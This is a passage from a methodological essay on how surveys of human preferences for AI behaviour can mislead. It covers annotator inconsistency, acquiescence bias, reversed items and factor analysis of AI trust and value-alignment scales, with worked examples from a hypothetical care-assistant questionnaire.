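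That gap is hard to justify, though a lay reader might take the second request, which was about maximising power output, for ordinary engineering. The equivalence of another pair is more doubtful. Both prompts are about finding weaknesses in an app, but only one adds that the weaknesses will not be exploited, and the researchers elsewhere treat a similar sign of good intentions as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. About 22% of people rated these two prompts more than 30 points apart, and some of them may have been reading carefully. Only 5% rated the third pair that far apart, which consisted of two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

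None of these are agreement ratings, and scoring a greeting out of 100 is a stranger task than saying whether a nurse should hear about missed medicine. A five-point scale also hides small changes in a person's answers that a slider records. Still, the finding that the same person can give very different answers to nearly the same question carries over to the company's questionnaire, and the company has so far asked each question only once.

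### Do the errors cancel?

One could reply that none of this matters in large samples, because one person's stray 5 offsets another's stray 1. Unstable answers may also be worth keeping. An annotator who prefers response A to response B in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object to giving the same treatment to answers that shift with the wording or to guesses, which have no preference behind them.

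Guesses don't cancel out when the aim is to compare averages. On a five-point scale, random answers average 3, so guessing moves a statement's average towards 3, and moves it further when more people guess. Suppose patients who have a view rate both the safety and the privacy statements 4.5 on average. One in ten patients guesses about safety, and four in ten guess about privacy because they have never thought about recordings or sleep data. The safety statements would then average 4.35 and the privacy statements 3.9.

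Safety average: 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.35

Privacy average: 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.90

Safety scores 0.45 higher, although patients who hold a view care equally about both. Surveying ten times as many people would make that misleading figure more precise but would not correct it.

Wording effects sometimes cancel out when ratings are averaged, but not always. In PluriHarms, the two prompts about the app had average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings almost entirely offset one another. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, a gap of about 15 points that adding more raters would not remove.

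Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that inconsistent annotators tend to rate prompts as less harmful. For each person, they measured how much ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Most people scored below 1, which suggests that their ratings had some structure. But the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If they are right, including the least reliable annotators makes an AI's training data more permissive.

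However, this measure doesn't separate careless annotators from discerning ones. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives 95 to everything that mentions self-harm will look consistent, while one who gives 95 to a request for methods and 10 to a question about warning signs will look inconsistent and have a lower average. At least part of the correlation could therefore come from people who draw finer distinctions, and removing them would make the data worse.

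Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but the filtering itself appears to have flipped about 11%. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to add the two together. A change of 11% would still matter to a developer who relies on five ratings per prompt, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

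### Tests that separate the cases

The simplest test is to ask people again. For a five-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting answers up to one point apart as consistent. That is lenient for a single statement, because someone who ticks boxes at random will meet it 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs of answers). The same person would meet it on all six of the company's statements only about 2% of the time. The company should therefore repeat the whole questionnaire once patients have had time to forget their answers. This would still miss people who tick the same box whatever the statement says.

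Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 PRISM participants after about 22 months, during which the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. The researchers showed each person the instructions for an AI that they had written in the first study, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. This is encouraging, but because participants saw their earlier answers, they could have recognised their own words and stood by them, and 47% edited the text when invited to.

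The same study also varied the method of asking, as Slovic recommends. Participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting. The two methods agreed on the favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. So most people were not guessing, but in about three trials in ten the favourite depended on whether they rated or ranked the conversations.

Paraphrases help identify answers that depend on wording. The company could give the "tell my nurse" version to 150 randomly chosen patients and the "report me" version to another 150. If ratings typically vary by about one point between patients, an average difference of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance. But comparing two groups reveals only a shift in the average, and would have missed most of the swings on the app prompts. The company would need to show the same patients both versions, a few weeks apart,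 to catch those. It should also ask a few of them what they took each version to mean. Researchers often skip this kind of check. In 38 of the 44 AI survey papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, participants gave no feedback during survey design.

A "no opinion" option lets people without a view say so, and adding one can change the results substantially. But people who do have a view can also choose it to avoid the effort of working out an answer. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that leaving the option out did not lower the quality of answers in nine experiments. The company could avoid this dispute by keeping the five boxes and adding a second question, "Had you thought about this before today?" If most of the patients who rated the recordings statement 3 say no, and their ratings have changed by the following month, the company has little basis for calling those 3s a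 moderate concern for privacy.

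## Agreeing with a statement whatever it says

Ruth agreed with four of the company's six statements. The third premise is that she did so because of their content. But some people tend to agree with almost any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. More than a hundred studies have found this tendency, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*.

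The habit is easiest to see when people rate a statement and its opposite. The company asked whether the assistant may pass sleep data to the insurer. Suppose it also asked whether the assistant should keep that data from the insurer. A patient mildly against sharing would answer 2 and 4, but various habits could change those answers.

| Habit | What the patient does | "May pass on my data" | "Should keep my data from my insurer" |
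|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rates the content | 2 | 4 |
| Acquiescence | Leans towards agreeing | 3 | 5 |
| Extreme responding | Prefers the ends of the scale | 1 | 5 |
| Midpoint responding | Prefers the middle | 3 | 3 |
| Careless answering | Ticks boxes without reading | 4 | 4, or any other pair |
| Social desirability | Gives the answers she thinks the company wants | 4 | 2 |

If the company flips the first rating and averages the two, the acquiescent patient gets (3 + 5) / 2 = 4, the same score as the patient with no such habit. Averaging doesn't correct the other habits. The patient who wants to please the company gets a 2, and nobody will notice because her two answers are consistent.

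### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations for why people agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people are polite by temperament and avoid friction. Others take the statement as a hint of what the researchers believe, and defer to them. Others satisfice, which means they do just enough work to produce an acceptable answer. People tend to look for reasons a statement is true before reasons it is false, so someone who stops early will mostly have found reasons to agree.

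This fits Zaller's account. Ruth might think of one of her considerations when she reads "The assistant should delete its recordings" and a different one when she reads "The assistant should keep its recordings", so she could agree with both and have a real reason each time.

Acquiescence also changes the effect of guessing. Random ticking gives an average rating of 3, but people who lean towards agreement when they have no view will average more than that. A statement can therefore gain support from patients who have never thought about it.

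### Adding a style term to the equation

The equation for a rating now needs one more term:

rating = intercept + loading × latent variable + style + error

Style is the number of points a person adds to every rating, whatever the statement says. This includes ratings of reverse-worded items, so style lowers those items' scores once the researchers flip the ratings.

Suppose Ruth's style is +0.5. The three safety statements are all positively worded, so her style adds 0.5 to her safety score. Two of the privacy statements are positively worded and one is reversed, so it adds only (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.17 to her privacy score. Her safety score is 0.67 higher than her privacy score, and half of that gap would come from her habit of agreeing.

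Style can also make unrelated values look related. Imagine that the company writes six statements for each value. Each has a loading of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.64 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The latent variables have a variance of 1, and style has a variance of 0.25, which means that patients typically differ from the average style by half a point. Style is unrelated to either value. Averaging six ratings divides the error variance by six but leaves the other parts as they are, so if all the items are positively worded, each score has this variance:

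0.6² + 0.25 + 0.64 / 6 = 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.107 = 0.717

Now suppose that concern for safety and concern for privacy are completely unrelated. The two scores still share style, which gives them a covariance of 0.25. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

0.25 / 0.717 = 0.35

The company would conclude that patients who care about safety also tend to care about privacy. If it had reversed three of the six items in each scale, style would have raised three scored ratings and lowered the other three by the same amount. The covariance, and therefore the correlation, would then be 0.

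The error can also go the other way. Let the two values have a true correlation of 0.7, and suppose that the safety items are all positively worded and the privacy items all reversed. Style now raises one score and lowers the other:

Covariance: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.252 − 0.25 = 0.002

Correlation: 0.002 / 0.717 = 0.003

Two closely related values would look unrelated.

Cronbach's alpha does not reveal this problem, and can even be higher for the worse questionnaire. With six positively worded items, alpha is 0.85, although the value accounts for only half of the variance in the score (0.36 / 0.717). With three of the items reversed, alpha falls to 0.66, although the value accounts for 77% of the variance (0.36 / 0.467). A researcher who requires an alpha of at least 0.70 would keep the first version and reject the second.

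### What happens when researchers reverse the statement

Researchers can measure the average size of the bias by randomly giving some people a statement and others its negation. If nobody acquiesced, the share who agree with the statement would match the share who reject the negation. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), did this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. In all but one case, more people appeared to hold the belief when given the original wording than when given the negation.

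Most of the questions were about facts or rumours, such as whether Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, but a few were about how people should behave. In one of these, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result of an election they narrowly lose, while only 52% disagreed that they "need not accept" it. These statements are not exact opposites, since a person can think that accepting defeat is right but not required. But imperfect negations don't explain the overall pattern, because the bias was no smaller in the 35 questions where the negation was unambiguous.

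Hill and Roberts suggest averaging the two versions, which here gives 66%. The average is correct only if acquiescence raises the result for one wording as much as it lowers the result for the other, and they did not test this. A principle could pass an approval threshold for use in an AI at 80% but fail it at 66%.

The size of the bias also depends on who answers. Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as older research had found. But the survey vendor had coded the education of 14 people as −3105. With those people removed, more educated respondents acquiesced more. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who discovered the error, repeated the US experiment in August 2025 on the original platform and on a higher-quality panel (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026).

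| Survey | Respondents | Average gap between wordings | Did more educated people acquiesce more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, December 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points | Yes |
| Same platform, August 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | Yes |
| Better panel, August 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | No |

Cruz and colleagues conclude that careless and fraudulent respondents produced the link with education, partly by claiming degrees they didn't have. The link was weaker but still present among people on the original platform who had passed every attention check, so the checks did not fully solve the problem. Random answers would not create a gap between the wordings, so at least some of the careless respondents must have favoured "true".

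The experiment also provides some evidence against the idea that people agree mainly because they don't know. If they did, a "Not sure" option should reduce the bias, but on the better panel the effect of wording was strongest when that option was available.

### Asking without a statement to agree with

Another way to avoid the problem is to replace the agreement scale with answers that fit the question. Instead of rating "The assistant should keep its fall sensor on all night", Ruth could say how many nights the sensor should be on, from "none" to "every night". Saris and colleagues call these item-specific answer options and compared them with agreement ratings in four experiments in the European Social Survey.

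Each respondent answered the same questions in two formats, about an hour apart, and randomly chosen groups received different formats. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the variation in answers into the person's opinion, the person's way of responding to that format, and random error. They defined a question's quality as the share that comes from the opinion.

| Topic | Countries | Quality with item-specific options | Quality with agreement or truth ratings |
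|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.18 to 0.40 |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Whom to allow into the country | 23 | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.21 to 0.47 |

The omitted question, whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, did badly in every format, probably because patients can't know the answer. Adding answer options to agreement scales did not help either, as five-point scales did slightly or clearly better than longer ones in both immigration experiments.

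These differences are large, but acquiescence may not be the main cause. Saris and colleagues point out that people also interpret "strongly agree" differently, with some using it when they are at the extreme of whatever the question is about and others when they are sure of their answer. In the experiment about jobs, agreement-style questions did worse almost entirely because of random error, which acquiescence would not explain. One of the immigration comparisons also changed the question. The item-specific version asked whether to allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the other asked whether to allow "more", so the answer depends on how many immigrants the respondent thinks are already arriving.

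Even so, the advantage appeared across topics and in nearly every country, whichever format came first. This gives the company a good reason to ask about nights, hours or numbers of missed doses wherever a behaviour can be expressed that way.

### Signs of response habits in ratings of AI

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 people in the United States rate AI answers to political questions. Each person read four answers and rated their agreement with seven statements about each one. Six statements were favourable, such as "This AI response is fair", and one, "This AI response is biased against my view", was reverse-worded. After the researchers flipped the ratings of the reverse-worded statement, these correlated less strongly with the others, which they attribute to the reverse coding.

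A style term would produce this pattern. With the numbers from the earlier example, two positively worded items correlate at 0.49, but a positive and a reversed item correlate at only 0.09. People may also have misread the reversed statement, or thought an answer was poor but not biased against them. These explanations are hard to separate with only one reversed statement. Stray and colleagues take the strong correlations as evidence of a single stable attribute, approval of AI responses, but a habit of agreeing could have contributed to those correlations.

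Habitual agreement is less of a problem for their comparisons between AI answers. They assigned the answers at random, so it should raise approval of all of them by about the same amount. Habitual agreement could make each side look more approving than it was, but it would not easily explain why answers that presented both sides so often received balanced approval.

In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) looked for response habits in three countries. They had 361 people rate AI-generated music from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, such as sweet, sad and cold. Japanese listeners gave an average rating of 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They also used the ends of the scale less, giving a 1 or 5 in 26% of their ratings, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy.

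The researchers use each person's average rating as an index of acquiescence, but someone who heard more emotion in the music would also have a high average. When they standardised each person's ratings, the overall difference between countries necessarily disappeared, because standardising gives every person an average of 0. Japanese listeners gave higher ratings to both positive and negative emotions, which is better evidence of a habit of agreeing, though a piece of music can sound both happy and sad.

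After the correction, listeners in different countries still heard different qualities in the same clips. Rough, dissonant clips, for instance, mostly sounded "sour" to listeners in Italy and Japan but "bitter" to those in Argentina.

### What the remedies cost

The most familiar remedy is to balance positively worded items with reversed ones, which is practical even in large surveys. *True or False* (2019) describes a questionnaire given to 12,987 Brazilian pupils, with three positively worded and three reversed items for each of 18 attributes. However, reversed items are harder to answer. For the two questions people could answer well, reliability was about 0.45 when Saris and colleagues asked what doctors "rarely" do, compared with 0.59 for "usually".

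Misreading also pulls scores towards the middle, as guessing does. Suppose a patient's true score on a balanced six-item scale is 4.5, but the patient doesn't notice that three items are reversed. The patient then scores 1.5 on those three items and 4.5 on the others, which averages 3. The same risk applies to the reversed items in the scale by Hegemann and colleagues.

Saris and colleagues also object that balancing gives someone who ticks 5 for everything an average of 3, which counts as a moderate view, even though there is no reason to think this person is moderate. Balancing prevents the habit of agreeing from favouring one side, but it doesn't show what the person thinks.

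Item-specific options avoid this problem but take more work, since the company has to write suitable answers for each question. Changing the format also breaks comparisons with earlier surveys, so Saris and colleagues accept that long-running surveys may have to keep their agreement ratings.

Researchers can also estimate style as a second latent variable that raises every rating, and separate it from the value statistically. This works best with reversed items. If all the items in the two-scale example are positively worded, a model without style, in which the loadings are 0.78 and the two values correlate at 0.41, fits the ratings as well as the true model, which includes style and two unrelated values. More patients would not help, because both models predict exactly the same variances and correlations. Even when the model does separate style from the value, researchers should check that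 the corrected scores are valid. *Controlling Acquiescence Bias with Multidimensional IRT Modeling* notes that their validity is sometimes ignored.

The simplest correction is to subtract each person's average rating from all of their ratings, but this can distort the results the most. If a patient scores 4.5 on safety and 4.1 on privacy, and the two scales have equally many items, all positively worded, her average is 4.3 and her corrected scores are +0.2 and −0.2. Every patient's two corrected scores will be equal and opposite, so the correlation between them will be −1 whatever the patients think. The distortion is smaller with more values. Schwartz recommends this correction for his ten-value questionnaire because he wants to know how people rank values against one another. But it removes any information about whether someone cares a great deal about all of them.

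### Is the bias small, or partly real?

Acquiescence may matter less than these examples suggest. On Cruz and colleagues' better panel, the wordings differed by 4.9 points, so each version was off by about 2.5 points if the bias is symmetric. An error that size would not change a choice between a rule with 60% support and one with 85%. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* notes that agree/disagree questions can inflate endorsement, but that the evidence is less clear on how acquiescence affects the relation between scores and other outcomes.

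A small average bias doesn't guarantee accurate correlations, though, because those depend on how much people differ in style. If every patient added half a point to every rating, averages would rise but correlations wouldn't change. Correlations could change without any shift in averages if some patients leaned towards agreeing and others leaned equally far towards disagreeing. The style variance of 0.25 in the example was an assumption. With a variance of 0.05, two unrelated values would correlate at only 0.10.

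A patient who seems to agree out of habit may mean what she says. If she agrees that the assistant should call an ambulance, tell the nurse and keep the fall sensor on, she may be happy for it to do a lot. Subtracting her average rating would then hide an attitude the company wants to know about. The clearest sign of a habit is agreement with two statements that contradict each other, but the company's six statements include no such pair.

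### Language models as respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of people, for instance to try out a questionnaire cheaply. Because the models learned from human writing, they might acquiesce too. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In one version of the questions, a model chose between two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". In others, it answered yes or no to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

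In English, all five models rejected the proposed label more often when asked whether they agreed than when choosing between two labels. For GPT-4o, rejections rose from 37% to 58% of 3,394 questions. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

In English, the models seem to have become more likely to reject whatever label a question proposed, which is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun concludes instead that they favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts fit that explanation less well. A consistent model should answer "no" to the "disagree" question as often as it previously chose the proposed label. GPT-4o chose that label 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times, so it said "yes, I disagree" more often than its earlier choices implied. The other four models did the same.

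These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and not all models show this pattern. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A correction that works for one model could therefore make another's answers worse.

Models also use rating scales differently from people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete the same 68-item questionnaire as the employees. Ratings within one questionnaire varied less for the models (standard deviation 0.79) than for the employees (1.19). Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them real people's answers closed the gap with human data. If the company tested its statements on simulated patients, it would learn little about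 how often real patients agree out of habit.

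## Whether items assigned to a value share a common cause

The company filed three statements under safety because they seemed to belong together. The fourth premise is that concern for safety influences patients' answers to all three. If it does, patients who rate one of these statements high should tend to rate the other two high as well. The usual way to check this is factor analysis, which looks for a few latent variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between items.

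### Finding factors in a table of correlations

Suppose 301 patients complete the questionnaire. After flipping the insurer item, the researchers calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates (the numbers are invented):

| | Ambulance | Nurse | Sensor | Records | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse** | 0.35 | | | | |
| **Sensor** | 0.40 | 0.56 | | | |
| **Records** | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | | |
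| **Deletion** | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.42 | |
| **Insurer** | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The safety items correlate with one another at 0.35 to 0.56 and the privacy items at 0.30 to 0.42. Correlations between a safety item and a privacy item are mostly around 0.1. The exception is the correlation between the fall sensor item and the item on deleting recordings, which is −0.05. Patients who dislike being monitored at home may rate the sensor low and deletion high, which would lower this correlation.

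In exploratory factor analysis, any item may load on any factor, and researchers must decide how many factors to keep. They usually look at the eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each successive dimension accounts for, with 1 equal to the variation of a single item. For the company's items, the first two eigenvalues are about 2.1 and 1.5, and the other four are below 1. The Kaiser criterion keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps those whose eigenvalues exceed the ones from random data of the same size. A third method is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order, in what is called a scree plot, and keep the factors that come before the line flattens out. All three methods point to two factors here, but they often give different answers when there are many items.

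The correlations don't determine which two factors to use. Take a simplified case in which the factors are uncorrelated, the sensor item loads 0.8 on factor A and 0 on factor B, and the deletion item loads 0 on A and 0.7 on B. To get the correlation that these loadings imply, multiply the two items' loadings on each factor and add the results:

0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.7 = 0

Now rotate both factors by 45 degrees. The sensor item loads 0.57 on each, and the deletion item loads −0.49 on one and 0.49 on the other:

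0.57 × (−0.49) + 0.57 × 0.49 = 0

The rotation leaves the implied correlation unchanged but changes what the factors mean. Before it, they looked like safety and privacy. Afterwards, one looks like a wish for protection of any kind, and the other like a preference for safety over privacy. Surveying more patients would not help researchers choose between these descriptions. By convention, they pick the rotation in which each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest, because that rotation is the easiest to interpret.

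Researchers also choose between varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, and oblique rotation, which lets them correlate. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, used an oblique rotation and found that two kinds of trust in AI correlated at 0.78, a correlation that varimax would have set to zero.

Suppose an oblique rotation of the company's data gives loadings of 0.5 for ambulance, 0.7 for nurse and 0.8 for sensor on one factor, and 0.6 for records, 0.7 for deletion and 0.5 for insurer on the other. These loadings are standardised, so they range from −1 to 1, whereas those in Ruth's equation are in rating points. The square of a loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for the sensor.

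### Testing a structure fixed in advance

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify beforehand which items load on which factor and set all other loadings to zero. Software then finds the values that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations. For the company's data, it keeps the loadings above almost unchanged and estimates that the two factors correlate at 0.18. The implied correlation between two items is the product of the numbers that connect them:

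Nurse and sensor: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 (observed: 0.56)

Sensor and deletion: 0.8 × 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.10 (observed: −0.05)

The model uses seven numbers (six loadings and the correlation between the factors) to reproduce fifteen correlations. The difference, eight, is its degrees of freedom. A statistic called chi-square, which is 28 here, measures the total misfit. Because it grows with the sample size, researchers mostly rely on indices that adjust for this or don't depend on it:

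| Index | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit per degree of freedom | √((28 − 8) / (8 × 300)) | 0.091 |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model with no correlations, which has a chi-square of 314 and 15 degrees of freedom | 1 − (28 − 8) / (314 − 15) | 0.933 |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between observed and implied correlations | Square root of the average squared gap | 0.044 |

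A better-fitting model has a higher CFI and a lower RMSEA and SRMR. How many of the limits the company's model meets depends on which paper's limits are used. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) required an RMSEA below 0.06, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an SRMR of at most 0.08, and the model meets only the SRMR limit. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set the limits at 0.07, 0.90 and 0.08 respectively, and the model would fail only on RMSEA.

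Nearly all the misfit comes from the sensor and deletion items. If the researchers allow these items to correlate for a reason other than the two factors, the model reproduces all fifteen correlations. This change is sensible if they can explain the extra link, for example as a dislike of monitoring, and if it appears again in a new sample. But if they keep adding links until the fit looks good, the fit no longer tests the model.

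### Why good fit does not name the factor

If the company analysed only its three safety statements, a one-factor model would fit perfectly whatever the statements measured. There are three correlations and three loadings, so the software can solve for the loadings exactly. The ambulance item's loading, for example, is:

√(0.35 × 0.40 / 0.56) = 0.5

Almost any three positive correlations would give an equally perfect fit. At least four items are needed before a one-factor model can fail.

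Larger models can also have alternatives that fit equally well. The correlation of 0.18 between the company's factors could arise because concern for safety makes people more careful about privacy, because concern for privacy makes them more careful about safety, or because a general unease about technology raises both. These three models imply exactly the same correlations between the six items, so they have the same chi-square and fit indices.

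Researchers name a factor by reading its items and deciding what they have in common. Ratings of the ambulance, nurse and sensor statements could correlate because of concern for safety, trust in the sensors, or comfort with an assistant that acts without asking. The company can distinguish these explanations only by adding statements for which they predict different results. One could be "The assistant should order my groceries without asking", which has little to do with safety. If it loads on the same factor as the ambulance statement, the factor probably reflects comfort with an assistant that acts without asking.

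Researchers also check for convergent validity, which means that measures of the same construct correlate, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different constructs don't correlate so closely that they might be measuring the same thing. A common test of discriminant validity is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items within a scale. For the company it is 0.098 / 0.395 = 0.25, well below the usual limits of 0.80 or 0.85. This is good evidence that the two sets of statements measure different things, but they could differ in something other than the value they express.

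### When wording and content coincide

The Perceived Value Alignment Scale by Hegemann and colleagues shows how much the factors found in ratings depend on researchers' decisions. After removing careless responses, they had 518 sets of ratings on 103 items. The Kaiser criterion indicated eight factors, parallel analysis indicated six, and the scree plot indicated two, because eigenvalues dropped from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third. They chose two, arguing that the other methods pick up many small, unstable factors when items in a large pool overlap in meaning. Their argument is reasonable, but other researchers could have chosen six factors from the same data.

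They then used varimax because it spread the items more evenly across the factors, though they acknowledged that the factors might correlate. They kept an item only if it loaded at least 0.60 on one factor and no more than 0.20 on the other. This removed 32 items for loading too weakly and 56 for loading on both factors. The factors therefore separate cleanly in the final scale partly because of how they selected the items.

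They named one factor "value understanding", with items such as "understands how its actions affect me", and the other "value manifestation", with items such as "The outcome mismatched what I had aimed for in this task". In a new sample of about 255 people, they dropped two more items. The two-factor model fitted the remaining thirteen well (CFI = 0.969, RMSEA = 0.058, SRMR = 0.047). Cronbach's alpha was 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for manifestation.

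However, all eight understanding items are positively worded and all five manifestation items are negatively worded. Hegemann and colleagues don't discuss this overlap or test whether wording explains the two factors. The manifestation factor originally included one positively worded item, about being able to influence the system's decisions. That item had the factor's lowest loading in the first sample (0.53) and loaded only 0.27 in the second, and they removed it.

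A habit of agreeing could produce two such factors from a single attribute. Suppose perceived alignment has a loading of 0.7 on every item. An unrelated habit of agreeing has a loading of 0.4 on the positively worded items and, after flipping, −0.4 on the negatively worded ones. The items would then correlate as follows:

Worded in the same direction: 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65

Worded in opposite directions: 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33

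A two-factor model would fit these correlations perfectly, with every loading at 0.81 and a correlation of 0.33 / 0.65 = 0.51 between the factors. The researchers would report two distinct components of alignment although there was only one. Adding a factor for negative wording would not distinguish the effect of wording from value manifestation, because with these thirteen items both factors would consist of the same five items. To tell them apart, the researchers would need negatively worded items about understanding and positively worded items about outcomes.

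There is some evidence that content matters too. Hegemann and colleagues showed 658 people a better or worse version of the same behaviour. A self-driving car made a left turn either carefully or riskily, and a travel agent planned a budget trip either to London in England, as requested, or to London in Ontario while ignoring the budget. The table gives the difference between the better and worse versions in standard deviations:

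| | Value manifestation | Value understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Travel agent | 0.96 | 0.45 |

If the two sets of items measured one attribute and differed only in wording, these differences should have been more alike. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation for differences this large, though it may be part of it. A bad outcome could lead people to agree with complaints more readily than to withdraw praise. Few people may think that a car "can put itself in my shoes" even when it drives well, so that rating has little room to fall.

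It is less clear that the content is about values. Almost anyone would consider a trip to the wrong London a failure, whatever their values, and an item about an outcome that "mismatched what I had aimed for" would also suit a customer satisfaction survey. Scores for manifestation correlated at 0.67 with ratings of the system's reliability and competence, although the HTMT between the two was 0.76, below the researchers' limit of 0.85. Both parts of the scale also correlated strongly with overall trust in the system (0.64 for manifestation and 0.60 for understanding).

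A stricter test would compare two travel agents that both book the right city, one favouring the cheapest journey and the other favouring the journey with the lowest emissions. If the scale measures perceived agreement on values, thrifty users should score the first agent higher and environmentally minded users should score the second higher.

### One factor where several qualities were expected

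Ratings of seemingly different qualities sometimes form a single factor. In Stray and colleagues' study of AI answers to political questions, seven statements covered approval, fairness, bias, whether the answer summarised the issue well, whether it included the respondent's view, whether the respondent trusted the AI, and whether they would use it again. In the resulting dataset, PARETO, which contains 208,152 ratings, all the correlations between statements were positive and moderate to strong after the researchers reversed the bias ratings.

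To support reading these correlations as evidence of a single attribute, Stray and colleagues note that ratings of news stories for accuracy, fairness and honesty also form a single factor. But positive correlations alone don't show a single factor. In the company's table, fourteen of the fifteen correlations are positive, yet the items form two factors.

A one-factor model could fit the PARETO ratings even if the raters see fairness and approval as different things. In 1920, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike found that army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were too closely related to be believable. He argued that the officers' general impression of each man had influenced all the ratings, which he called a halo effect. Similarly, someone who likes an AI answer may tick "agree" for fairness and for the quality of the summary without considering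 them separately.

The one-sided answers in PARETO support this explanation. Stray and colleagues had a model argue for one side of an issue and state that side's arguments as facts. People on that side gave these answers their highest approval, and the paper reports that the general results were the same for the other statements, including the one about fairness. An answer that leaves out the opposing arguments isn't fair in the sense that matters to someone who wants a balanced assistant, though some people may sincerely think that an argument for their own side is fair.

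People distinguished the qualities better in their own words. When they liked a balanced answer, 66% of their comments mentioned balanced presentation, compared with 14% when they liked a one-sided answer. In the same comments, 10% of those on balanced answers mentioned agreement with the person's own view, compared with 36% of those on one-sided answers. An AI model classified the comments, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that people can give two answers equally high ratings for quite different reasons.

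The ratings can still be used for their main purpose, finding answers that people on both sides approve of, because that only requires them to measure approval. A developer who wanted to train a model to be fair would need different evidence, since the fairness ratings may mostly reflect whether people liked the answer.

A scale with one item per quality has a related problem. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 people in the UK how far they trusted their main language model to do eight things, including give accurate information, keep data secure, be fair and avoid harmful content. Correlations between the answers ranged from 0.43 to 0.67. The first eigenvalue was 5.15 and the second only 0.67, so the researchers treated the eight items as measures of a single construct, perceived trustworthiness.

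These items could not have produced a separate privacy factor, because only one of them was about privacy. Factor analysis needs several privacy items to show that they share something beyond general trust. With only one, it cannot separate what is specific to privacy from random error, and the two together made up 56% of the variance in the data security item. All eight items also began with "I trust my primary LLM will", which may have encouraged people to report their general trust each time.

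The fit was also weaker than expected if the items measured a single construct. A plain one-factor model of eight items has 20 degrees of freedom, but the reported model had 17, so it allowed for three extra links between items. Even so, its RMSEA was 0.09. Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute this value to chance, because RMSEA is unreliable in models with few degrees of freedom. But when they simulated 2,000 datasets in which their model was true, about 95% of the RMSEA values fell between 0.05 and 0.08, so 0.09 would be unusual for a correct model.

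People did rate the eight qualities differently on average. Data security scored 5.9 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for performing well across topics. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that a total score can hide a rise in perceived accuracy and a fall in perceived privacy. A developer who tracked only the total could miss that users had become more worried about their data.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

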